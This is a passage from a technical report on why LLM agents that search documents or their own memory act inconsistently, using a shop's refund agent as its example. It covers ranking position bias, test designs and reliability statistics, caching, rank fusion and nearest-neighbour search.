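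This shows that having to look up instructions can change how an agent acts, but the test did not vary a ranking. The measures also leave out most of what a tool call contains. Refunds of $40 and $400 would look the same if the agent used the same tool at the same point.

### The order of products and what agents buy

The clearest evidence that ranking changes actions comes from simulated shopping. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied features such as price and rating, and asked an agent to choose a good product for someone with no particular requirements. The agent bought a product by adding it to the cart.

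They used roughly 3,800 to 4,000 choices per model to estimate how position affects the chance that a product is bought. If position had no effect, each of eight otherwise identical products would be bought 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply the following shares instead.

| Model | Best position | Share | Worst position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
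| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. Position also mattered when the agents received a ranked text list instead of a web page. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first place, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect.

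Order matters less when the customer's needs determine the choice. In a separate test where only one product met the customer's stated budget, colour or brand, the newest models in the study picked it almost every time. The order of the results should hardly matter if the homeware shop's customer wants the same lamp again, but it could determine the purchase if any similar lamp will do.

Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products themselves, so their results don't show how often a real shop's search reorders products. A model update can also change what an agent buys, even when the products appear in the same order. When Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from its preview version to the official release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

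Sellers can influence purchases without changing the ranking. In another experiment, a language model rewrote one product's description and was told not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised the share by 23.6 points. Such rewrites change the corpus deliberately, but not necessarily dishonestly.

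### Searching the agent's own memory

Some agents also search records of their earlier cases. This corpus grows whenever the agent stores a new case, so two identical requests on the same day may search different snapshots. If the shop's agent has 100 stored cases and adds ten similar ones a day, the displacement formula predicts that, on average, 91% of a retrieved list will remain after one day and 25% after 30 days.

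An agent that stores its past decisions can also repeat its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly refuses a refund for a broken lamp bought on sale and stores the case as a precedent. When a similar complaint arrives, the agent may retrieve that case, refuse again, and store the second refusal too. Whether a customer gets a refund could then depend on the order in which complaints arrived.

There is little direct evidence on how retrieval changes an agent's actions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses the simulated bank to study agents that learn from feedback on earlier cases while the model stays unchanged. The benchmark's main measure, pass^k, does not show whether a different memory caused a different action. A researcher could test this by repeating Ning and Li's comparison with two snapshots of the memory, looking at tool calls instead of answers.

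## How to measure retrieval instability in an agent

Suppose the homeware shop's agent refuses a refund that it approved last week for a customer with the same problem. The cause could be the customer's wording, the pages the shop has added since, the search service or a random draw in the model. A single before-and-after comparison can't show which, so a tester has to vary each one independently and run every combination several times.

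### A test with crossed conditions

The test crosses three choices:

- The request keeps its original wording, or a paraphrase expresses the same need.
- The agent works with the old snapshot of the corpus or with the new one.
- Retrieval is live or replayed. With live retrieval, the agent writes its own queries and can search the snapshot repeatedly. With replayed retrieval, the software turns off the search tool and gives the agent a saved list, which is always the one that the original wording retrieved from that snapshot.

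This makes eight combinations. Someone should first check that each paraphrase expresses the same need, and set aside any request if the update changed its correct answer.

The tester then counts how often two runs of the same request end in different decisions when the runs come from different combinations. The baseline is the rate for two runs from the same combination. Subtracting it from the first rate gives the excess, as in Ning and Li's excess answer churn, but with decisions instead of answers. Each combination needs at least two runs, because a run compared with itself always agrees.

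The table gives invented results for 100 refund requests, before and after the shop adds 20 pages on returns. For simplicity, the baseline is the same for both wordings and both snapshots.

| What differs between the two runs | Replayed: decisions differ | Replayed: excess | Live: decisions differ | Live: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | – | 10% | – |
| Wording (old snapshot) | 8% | 2 points | 21% | 11 points |
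| Snapshot (original wording) | 14% | 8 points | 15% | 5 points |
| Snapshot (paraphrase) | 14% | 8 points | 22% | 12 points |

When both runs receive the same wording and the same saved list, they differ in 6% of pairs, and only the model's randomness can cause this. Letting the agent search adds 4 percentage points, either because the agent writes different queries from run to run or because the search returns different lists for the same query. Resending the logged queries to the snapshot would show which.

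Rewording shifts the result by 11 points with live retrieval but by only 2 with saved documents. Most of the effect therefore comes from the documents that the new words retrieve, and a small part comes from the model's reaction to the words themselves. Hamman and colleagues used the same comparison to separate the retriever's effect from the model's.

With the original wordings, the update has an effect of 8 points when the agent must decide from the saved list and 5 points when it can search for itself, which suggests that further searches repair some of the damage. With paraphrases, the effect when the agent can search for itself is 12 points, so a tester who used only the original wordings would miss more than half of it.

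Replay is less informative for an agent that normally searches ten times, because one saved list can't supply the results of later searches. The tester can instead replay the first search and send later queries to the snapshot. This isolates the effect of the first list, although runs can retrieve different documents from the second search onwards.

For a yes-or-no decision, the excess has a simple formula. If the agent approves a request with probability p under one condition and q under the other, two runs from different conditions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs from the same condition disagree with an average probability of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference is

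excess = (p − q)²

An excess of 11 points could therefore mean that 11 of the 100 requests switch completely, or that the chance of approval moves by 50 percentage points for 44 of them. Telling these cases apart requires the results for each request.

A set of 100 requests is also too small for the finer comparisons in the table. When Ning and Li tested a second model on 100 questions, they estimated an effect of 8.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 14.25. With that much uncertainty, if the estimate were 2 points, the true effect could easily be zero.

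### Changing one condition at a time

Published studies mostly vary one condition at a time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out desktop tasks three times under each condition and counted a task as reliably solved if all three runs succeeded. With the randomness removed from the model's output, one agent reliably solved a net 20 fewer tasks, while two others solved 20 and 19 more. After cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably solved a net 20 fewer. When the instructions were rewritten to state exactly what counted as success, GPT-5 reliably solved a net 48 more. A vague request can therefore cause much of the variation between runs, so a tester should rule it out before attributing the variation to the search.

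To judge whether such changes exceed chance, they used McNemar's test. If b tasks become reliable and c tasks stop being reliable, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test detects a net gain or loss, so it misses changes that cancel out, as average accuracy does, and can't replace the excess. If an update makes 4 refund requests reliable and 12 unreliable, the test statistic is 64/16, or 4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the update makes 12 reliable and 12 unreliable, the statistic is zero even though 24 requests have changed.

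### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agreement between runs does not make them right, so a test also needs a measure of repeated success. For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability ρ, pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does:

pass^k = ρᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

A tester doesn't know ρ and has only c successes from n runs. The standard estimates are

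pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is the share of those groups of k in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, there are ten groups of three, and four of them contain no failure, so pass^3 is 0.4.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because it counts the same run more than once as if it were a new attempt. Here, that estimate would be 0.8³, or 0.51. They also warn against applying the formula to an average over tasks. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate and its true pass^3 are both 50%, but the formula gives 0.5³, or 12.5%.

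The two measures can differ widely. One desktop agent in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' study solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The first figure is useful if someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with code. The shop can't choose the best of several refunds after issuing them, so pass^k is the relevant measure for its agent.

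An agent that always fails has a pass^k of zero, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures predictability separately with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

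| Successes in five runs | pass^3 | pass@3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Outcome consistency is also too high on average when there are few runs. A task with even odds of success should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs never split evenly.

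### Comparing what agents do along the way

Rabanser and colleagues define three more consistency measures, all from 0 to 1:

- Consistency in the types of action compares how often each run used each tool. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ.
- Consistency in order counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the average from 1.
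- Consistency in cost is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of a resource divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as money, time and calls.

Suppose one run looks up the order, searches the policies and issues a refund, while another swaps the first two steps. Both runs use each of the three tools once, so consistency in types is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of three actions, so consistency in order is 0.33. If runs cost $0.10 on average with a standard deviation of $0.05, consistency in cost is exp(−0.5), or 0.61.

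The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, running each task five times. The agents were much more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order they took them. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because choosing different types of action also changes the sequence, while reordering the same actions doesn't change the proportion of each type. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

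These measures don't show whether retrieval caused a difference. The assistant tasks involve browsing the web, so changes in the web could explain some of the variation. Every search also counts as the same action, whatever the query. The separate score for paraphrased prompts is average accuracy on the paraphrases divided by average accuracy on the originals, so it can be a perfect 1 even if many tasks change from success to failure and equally many change from failure to success. Testing retrieval therefore also requires recording each query, the ranked list it returned and the details of each tool call.

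*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared agents' tool calls across repeated runs of the same task. The study ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. The sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, but the arguments (the values that the agent fills in, such as a date or a search phrase) averaged only 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, argument similarity fell to 0.52. In 60% of the runs that diverged, the first difference came within the first two steps.

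Model and task combinations with more consistent tool sequences were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest, while consistency in arguments was not significantly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that varying arguments are harmless. That may hold for "Alice" and "alice" in a contact search that ignores capital letters, but search queries are also arguments, and changing one word in a query can alter a ranked list. The link between consistent tool sequences and correctness may also have a simpler explanation, since hard or vague tasks could lower both consistency and correctness.

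### Variation when nothing changes

Measuring the effect of an index update requires separating it from variation that would have occurred anyway. In 60,000 runs of coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues had each agent attempt the same 500 tasks ten times. Each agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

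Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than average scores do. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times each on 108 professional tasks, where each result counted as pass, partial or fail. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks had different results across the five runs.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested coding agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent software and model 52 times. On their accuracy scale, repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

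Neither coding study involved a ranked search engine, so a change in an agent's score after an index update is weak evidence that the update caused the change.

### How many runs, and how many tasks

If a score has a standard deviation of σ from one run to the next, the number of runs that each of two agents needs to reveal a true difference of δ is about

n = 15.7 · σ² / δ²

The standard deviation σ was typically 1.5 points in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. They estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level takes about 9 runs per agent for a gain of 2 points, and about 36 for a gain of 1 point. Each run is a full pass through all 500 tasks, so the smaller gain requires 18,000 attempts per agent. Using a fifth of the tasks would not reduce that total, because scores on a smaller set vary more and the test would need about five times as many passes.

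More runs can't make up for too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in an average success rate into a part that comes from differences between tasks and a part that comes from differences between runs of the same task. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance of the average = τ² / M + v / (M · N)

Here τ² is the variance of true success rates across tasks, and v is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the variance within a task. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

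In their example, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025. Grouping the results by task gives 0.073, almost three times as large. The formula gives a typical standard error of 0.068 for such tasks, and unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would only lower it to 0.065. Dividing the 400 runs among 40 tasks would lower it to 0.050.

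The shop's budget is therefore best used on more requests if it wants to predict how the agent will treat customers in general, and on more runs if it wants to know whether the agent handles a particular request reliably. In the crossed test, every request is run under every condition, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. The remaining variation between requests comes from differences in how much the change affects each one. A tester could also add a level for wordings, between requests and runs, to measure how much variation comes from paraphrasing.

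Some researchers report the split as a single number, the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a measure of inconsistency and notes that the variance within tasks also includes the effects of time-outs, retries and changes in outside services. The number is easy to misread because an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has an intraclass correlation of 0, as does an agent with a 50% chance on every task, since neither has any variance between tasks.

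### A release check for corpus updates

Engineers usually test a new model before they release it, but a rebuilt index can change an agent's behaviour just as much. Ning and Li propose a check in four stages:

1. Fix the comparison. Choose the questions without looking at how the system answers them, name the old and new snapshots, and keep the prompt, settings and number of documents the same. If the search itself varies, either save its results or let it vary in the repeated runs too.
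2. Collect at least two answers per question from each snapshot. Alternate the order, in case the model provider's service drifts during the test, and keep failures such as "UNKNOWN", because replacing them would distort the baseline.
3. Compare the answers without letting the judge know which snapshot they came from or which answer is correct. Report the disagreement within and between snapshots, the excess, and its confidence interval.
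4. Examine the questions whose answers changed consistently, along with changes in correctness and in the retrieved documents. A person reviews the changes with the greatest consequences before anyone decides whether to release the update.

They recommend this procedure but have not tested it as a release policy, so nobody knows how many harmful updates it would stop or how many good ones it would delay. They also give no general threshold, because a changed answer may be an improvement. The shop might accept many changes in answers about lamp care but review every change in who gets a refund.

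The check would need further changes for an agent that takes actions. For the refund agent, the tester would compare tool calls, including the amount and recipient, and would restore a copy of the order database before each run.

### Frozen collections and live search

A frozen collection is a fixed set of documents with its own search tool, so a tester can repeat a search months later. *CAFE* (2026) notes that live search reflects realistic browsing conditions but makes controlled tests hard to reproduce because its results change.

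DeepResearchGym, the public service that supplied the shards for Ning and Li's test, also offers ClueWeb22, a collection of about 87 million English web pages from 2022. When an agent opens a page, the service returns the archived text instead of the current version. To test whether this changes the assessment of a system, Ning and colleagues ran five research agents on 1,000 questions, first with each agent's usual commercial search and then with the frozen collection. They scored how many key points each report covered.

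The agents generally kept their ranking, and most scored slightly higher with the frozen collection. The frozen collection had an advantage because the key points came from pages that searchers had clicked on in ClueWeb22. OpenDeepSearch and an agent from Hugging Face were nearly tied with commercial search, each covering about 33% of the key points, but they covered 43% and 35% with the frozen collection. Scores for individual questions agreed less closely between the two setups than average scores did, especially for how well the cited sources supported the claims. A frozen collection is therefore better for comparing agents than for predicting how an agent will perform on a particular question on the live web.

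A fixed document collection also lets a tester change only the retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 difficult questions with a collection of 100,195 documents. People checked that the documents contained the evidence for each answer, and the team added similar but unhelpful pages to make the search harder. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong embedding model, which also needed slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with BM25 and 35.4% with the embedding model, but 93.5% when it received all the evidence directly, so most of its failures came from not finding the documents.

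Such a collection is easier to search than the web in one respect, because its builders made sure it contains the answers. To test whether its size mattered, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until it held 9.8 million documents. This is nearly a hundredfold increase, though they describe it as tenfold. The share of evidence that the embedding model found in its top five fell only from 14.5% to 11.6%. The displacement formula predicts that about 1% of the old results would have stayed if the added pages had resembled the old ones. The small loss shows that few of the new pages ranked highly for these questions, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of adding documents on the same topics. *CORE* (2026) uses a harder version that searches for answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions in 553 million web documents, from a collection that others built independently of the benchmark.

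Freezing the documents also removes some of the instability a tester may want to measure, such as new pages, changes to a commercial ranking and different results from different machines. The shop could use frozen snapshots of its own pages to find causes of instability. For the courier's damage deadline, it would have to repeat the live search and save every response with its date. Some of those repeats should run at almost the same time, as a baseline.

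### Judge error and cost

Comparing answers by meaning usually requires another language model as a judge, and its mistakes affect the result. Suppose the true rate of disagreement is D and the judge mislabels a share e of all pairs at random. The measured rate is then

D + e · (1 − 2D)

Subtracting the baseline removes most of this error and leaves the true excess multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of pairs the judge mislabels. If the judge mislabels 4% of pairs, a true baseline of 10% is measured as about 13%, but a true excess of 11 points is measured as about 10. Errors that depend on the snapshot do not cancel. For example, if the new documents lead to longer answers and the judge tends to treat longer answers as different, the measured excess will be too high.

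Changing the judge can move the estimate by a point or two. On the 50 questions that two judges assessed in Ning and Li's study, the excess was 9.5 points with the original judge and 11 with the other. Sediqin and colleagues take the majority of three votes from the judge, which reduces random errors but not a bias shared by all three.

Software can compare a refund's amount and recipient exactly, so checking them doesn't require a judge. But software that grades whole tasks can still be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Sediqin and colleagues reran the benchmark's grader on the same output and found that some recorded passes now scored zero.

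The full crossed test is expensive because it takes 4,000 runs (eight combinations, 100 requests and five runs of each). In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, the same coding job on the same model cost an estimated $0.08 per run with one agent program and $1.86 with another, mainly because the provider could reuse more of the first program's earlier input, which it billed at a lower price. At those rates, 4,000 runs would cost $320 or $7,440. A refund request is probably a smaller job than theirs, but the choice of agent software could still affect the bill more than the number of runs does.

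Comparing the retrieved lists first takes much less computation, because it doesn't require running the agent. The shop can send both wordings of each request to both snapshots and look for requests where the page that decides the refund enters or leaves the top five. It should run the agent most often on those requests. It should also run a random sample of the remaining requests, because the selected ones alone would make the agent look less stable than it is, and because the agent's own queries may expose problems that the customers' wording did not.

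## Making the retrieval layer steadier

If the shop's engineers use tests to trace a changed refund decision to the search, they can choose from several remedies. Each addresses a particular cause of instability, and most raise costs or reduce speed or relevance.

### Keeping versions and a way back

An engineer who wants to repeat a run's searches months later needs more than the queries and the results. The log for each run should also identify:

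- the snapshot of the corpus and the rule for splitting pages into passages
- the index file
- the exact versions of the embedding model and any reranker
- the search settings, such as k and any filters.

Saving the index file is safer than saving only the instructions for building it, because loading the same pages in a different order can change the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing a version and an indexing time with every passage, so that an auditor can tell which version the model saw. It also warns that a distributed database may not make new embeddings searchable immediately. A test that starts right after an update could therefore search a partly updated index.

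Old versions take up little space. A million embeddings, each made of 768 32-bit numbers, need about 3 gigabytes. *LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) describes a system that keeps current passages in a fast index and older ones in cheaper storage. In a test with 100 documents, searching the current version took less than a tenth of a second and searching past versions took less than two seconds, but the test was too small to show how the design would scale.

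With both snapshots available, engineers can run the release check on the new one while the old one serves customers. They can also switch back if complaints follow, but this brings back old facts along with the old ranking. If the shop has just cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, the old snapshot still contains the 30-day page. The engineers would do better to index the current pages with the old embedding model and settings.

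An agent's memory needs similar care. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that restores the memory to an earlier version and then updates the search index on a "best-effort" basis. If the index update failed, the agent could still retrieve a record that the rollback had removed, such as one of a wrongly refused refund.

A company that uses a supplier's search service may not be able to inspect the snapshot. *V3DB* (2026) presents a database that can prove, when challenged, that a list of results came from a snapshot its operator had publicly committed to. Such a proof would expose an unannounced change to the index, but it would not show that the results were relevant.

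### Caching and replay

When an agent serves real customers, caching stores a search result and reuses it if the query comes up again, as replay does in a test. Both make a search repeatable, but only while the query stays the same. If random sampling changes "damaged" to "broken" in the query, a cache that compares exact text won't find the stored result.

A semantic cache reuses a result for any query whose embedding is close enough to a stored one. An agent that rewords a query can then get the same documents again, but it can also get them for a similar query that means something different. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, tested 20 pairs of similar queries with different meanings. A cache that checked only similarity would have matched all 20 pairs. Their system, FreshCache, also checks that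 both queries name the same things, and this check blocked 15 of the false matches.

Stored results also go out of date. FreshCache estimates the probability of this as

P(stale) = 1 − 2^(−m · t / h)

Here t is the age of the stored item and h is the half-life, the time in which half the pages of that kind change. The factor m is 1.5 for a finished answer, 1.2 for a list of web addresses and 1 for the text of a page. FreshCache reuses an item only if the estimate is at most 10% for an answer, 20% for a list of addresses or 35% for page text. Solving the formula for t gives the longest time FreshCache can keep each item.

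| Type of fact | Half-life | Answer | List of addresses | Page text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days | 5.9 days | 14 days |
| Company policies | 16 days | 1.6 days | 4.3 days | 9.9 days |
| News and finance | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 4.0 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |

History pages have a half-life of only 22 days because the researchers counted any change to the main text. A language model judged that 34% of 396 such changes affected the answer.

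For the courier's damage deadline, the shop could store the list of web addresses for four days and download the pages afresh each time. The agent would then read the current text of the same sources on each run. However, new pages could not enter the list until it expired, and if the first search missed the courier's terms, every customer in those four days would be affected.

After 24 hours, 14.9% of the results that an older semantic cache reused came from pages that had changed, compared with 3.3% for FreshCache using the formula and 0.1% for a version using a small neural network. These figures count only page changes, so they exclude cases where the cache returned an up-to-date result for the wrong question.

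Caching also saves time and money. *ToolCaching* (2026) reports that a search takes 0.7 to 2 seconds and that a thousand searches cost about $5. It warns against caching every tool call, because some calls change things in the outside world. If a cache responded to a second customer's refund request by returning the stored confirmation of the first, the second customer would never receive the money.

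### Combining several wordings

An agent can also search with several wordings and merge the lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), gives document d the score

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank(d))

The sum runs over the lists that contain the document, and 60 is the conventional constant. Because RRF uses only ranks, it can merge lists whose scores are on different scales. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), which describes an agent for fluid dynamics simulations, gives this as the reason for using RRF to merge the results of a query and three rewordings of it.

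The table applies RRF to the two searches from the lamp case and a third wording. The middle columns give each page's rank.

| Page | "arrived damaged … refund" | "came broken … money back" | "refund for delivery damage" | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: How refunds work | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.0487 |
| B: Returning sale items | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.0484 |
| C: Return shipping | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.0471 |
| D: Delivery damage | 4 | – | 1 | 0.0320 |
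| E: Processing times | 5 | – | 5 | 0.0308 |
| F: Sale dates | – | 3 | – | 0.0159 |
| G: Price adjustments | – | 5 | – | 0.0154 |

The second customer's wording missed page D, but the merged top five includes it.

With lists this short, RRF works much like a vote, because a page in two lists always beats a page in one. A page ranked fifth in two lists scores 0.0308, while a page ranked first in a single list scores 0.0164. If the third wording had also missed page D, page F would have outranked it and the delivery damage policy would have dropped out.

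### Does fusion improve the results?

The strongest evidence for merging results from several wordings of a query is fairly old and uses queries written by people. Benham, Mackenzie and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting Search Performance Using Query Variations*, searched 52 million web pages with the UQV100 wordings and merged the results by adding up BM25 scores. The average NDCG@10 rose from 0.182 with one wording to 0.210 with two, 0.236 with five and 0.254 with ten, but only to 0.262 with a hundred.

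Searching with many wordings takes much more computing, so they also tried merging the results for common wordings in advance and combining that ranking with the results of a new query. On 500 new queries, the method with the best average raised NDCG@10 from 0.170 to 0.243. It improved results by more than 10% for 345 queries and worsened them by more than 10% for 93. They assumed that software would always match a new query to the right group of old ones.

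Rewordings written by a language model did less well at Dell. In *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026) added one rewording to each of 115 synthetic support queries and merged the two result lists with RRF. With the instructions that asked for the most varied rewordings, the right article appeared in the top ten for 44.4% of queries, down from 50.4%. It appeared in the top three for 40.9%, up from 36.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Retrieval took about a fifth longer.

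The low overlap between the lists probably explains both changes. The original query and its rewording shared only about one of their top ten results, so nearly every document appeared in only one list. The merged top ten was therefore roughly the top five from each list, and articles that the original query had ranked sixth to tenth usually dropped out.

*Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (Han, 2026) reports a much smaller test, which varied the number of rewordings for three queries on a collection of 100 papers. The average share of the relevant papers that reached the top five was 0.493 with one rewording, 0.527 with two and 0.493 with four. The whole difference comes from one query with ten relevant papers, whose share rose from 0.4 to 0.5, a gain of one paper. Because the gain was so small and Han assigned the relevance labels, the result is not evidence that two rewordings are better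 than four.

Larger systems still use the method. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, merged up to seven queries per request on a collection of 553 million documents. They removed near-copies first, because an estimated 39.6% of the documents have a duplicate. They did not compare merging with a single query, so their scores don't show how much it helped.

All four studies measured relevance. To measure stability, a researcher would have to take two separate sets of wordings for the same need, merge the results within each set, and compare the two merged lists. A language model's rewordings can also differ from run to run, which adds variation unless the software stores them.

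### Exact search and guarantees for every query

Approximate indexes can miss documents that are close to the query. In vector search, recall means the share of the true nearest neighbours that the index finds, whether or not they are relevant. An average recall of 0.99 could mean that every query misses one neighbour in a hundred, or that 99 queries out of a hundred find all their neighbours and the other finds none.

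Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99, but about 6% to 7% of queries still missed at least one of their ten nearest neighbours. When they tuned the indexes using stored items in place of real queries, 20% to 98% of real queries missed at least one. Updates also lowered recall. In one test with the top 100 results, the share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3% after five rounds of updates that each replaced a tenth of the data.

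Their own method, PQR-Search, guarantees for every query q that

Pr[Recall(q) < τ] ≤ δ

where τ is the target recall and δ is the permitted chance of failure. It works as follows:

1. When building the index, the software rotates all embeddings in a random direction and stores a very short code for each.
2. For each query, it computes exact distances to some promising documents. The k-th smallest of these distances becomes the search radius.
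3. It uses the short codes to discard documents that appear to lie outside the radius.
4. It computes exact distances for the rest and returns the k nearest.

The only possible error is discarding a true neighbour in step 3. The random rotation gives the codes' errors a known distribution, so the software can limit the chance of losing any given neighbour to some β. The expected number of losses is then at most kβ. If the target allows m misses, Markov's inequality limits the chance of exceeding it to

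kβ / (m + 1)

For an agent that reads five documents and must not miss any, k is 5 and m is 0. Limiting the failure rate to 1% therefore requires a β of 0.002.

The guarantee depends on the rotation and not on the data, so it still holds after insertions and deletions as long as nobody uses knowledge of the rotation to choose documents or queries. In 4,176,000 trials without updates, the method missed its target 45 times. A single query took about 2.5 times as long as with an HNSW index tuned to the average. A query that fails can keep failing until the index gets a new rotation.

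Exact search compares the query with every embedding and avoids the problem completely. In *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, Lin (2024) measured 290 queries per second for exact search and 330 for HNSW on 57,638 passages. On 2.7 million passages, the rates were 15 and 140. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *As We May Search*, searched a million passages on a laptop and found that HNSW lost only 2% in quality. For very small collections, exact search can be faster, and *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) finds that HNSW becomes preferable only at a few thousand embeddings. The homeware shop has about a thousand pages, so it has no reason to use an approximate index.

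Missed neighbours may not matter much for ordinary questions. In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026) lowered recall from 1 to 0.4 on five question-answering benchmarks, and answer quality barely changed. The documents that replaced the missing ones were almost as close to the query. This result is less reassuring when the answer depends on a rule that appears on only one page.

Exact search and recall guarantees don't help with rewording, because they only help the search find the documents nearest to the query's embedding, even if the customer's wording has moved that embedding towards the wrong page.

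### Longer lists and reranking

With a larger k, an important page can drop further in the ranking and still be retrieved. When a corpus grows by a quarter with similar documents, a page in fourth place stays in the top five 74% of the time and in the top ten 99.9% of the time.

Replacing the retriever shows a similar pattern. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25 with newer retrievers and counted the queries for which BM25 had found a relevant passage but the new retriever did not. On a set of financial questions, the embedding model E5 found no relevant passage for 4% of the queries where BM25 had ranked one first, and for 25% of those where BM25's highest-ranked relevant passage was sixth to tenth.

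Tasks that need several documents are more fragile. On HotpotQA, when the top ten results had to include only one relevant passage, the embedding model BGE failed on 2.2% of the questions where BM25 succeeded. When they had to include all the relevant passages, it failed on 13.7%.

Many systems retrieve a long list of pages and then use a reranker to shorten it, because a longer list takes more compute to read and contains more distracting pages. This moves the sensitive cut-off from the retriever to the reranker. The reranker may assess relevance more accurately, but its ranking can also change with the wording or order of the candidates.

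Yoon, Kim and Hwang (2024), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Listwise Reranking with Positional Invariance on Temporal Generalizability*, tested ListT5, a reranker that gives every passage the same position codes so that it can't favour one for its place in the list. It raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.161 to 0.224 on LongEval data from five months after the training period, and from 0.137 to 0.182 on data from seven months after. However, reranking did not make quality steadier, since the score fell by 19% between the two dates with reranking and by 15% without it.

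Reranking can bring only a small gain when the first search is strong. In Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues' system, reranking with a recent OpenAI model raised nDCG@10 from 0.640 to 0.656. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.037, so the true gain may have been zero.

### Hybrid search

Hybrid search merges keyword and embedding results, often with reciprocal rank fusion (RRF). It can still find a page when a synonym causes BM25 to miss it or when the embedding model handles a product code badly. Irankhah and Arif tested whether hybrid search also reduces the disruption from changing retrievers. The table compares BGE alone with BGE and BM25 merged by RRF, using ten passages in each case. "Lost" is the number of queries that only the old BM25 search served, and "net gain" is the number of newly served queries minus the number lost.

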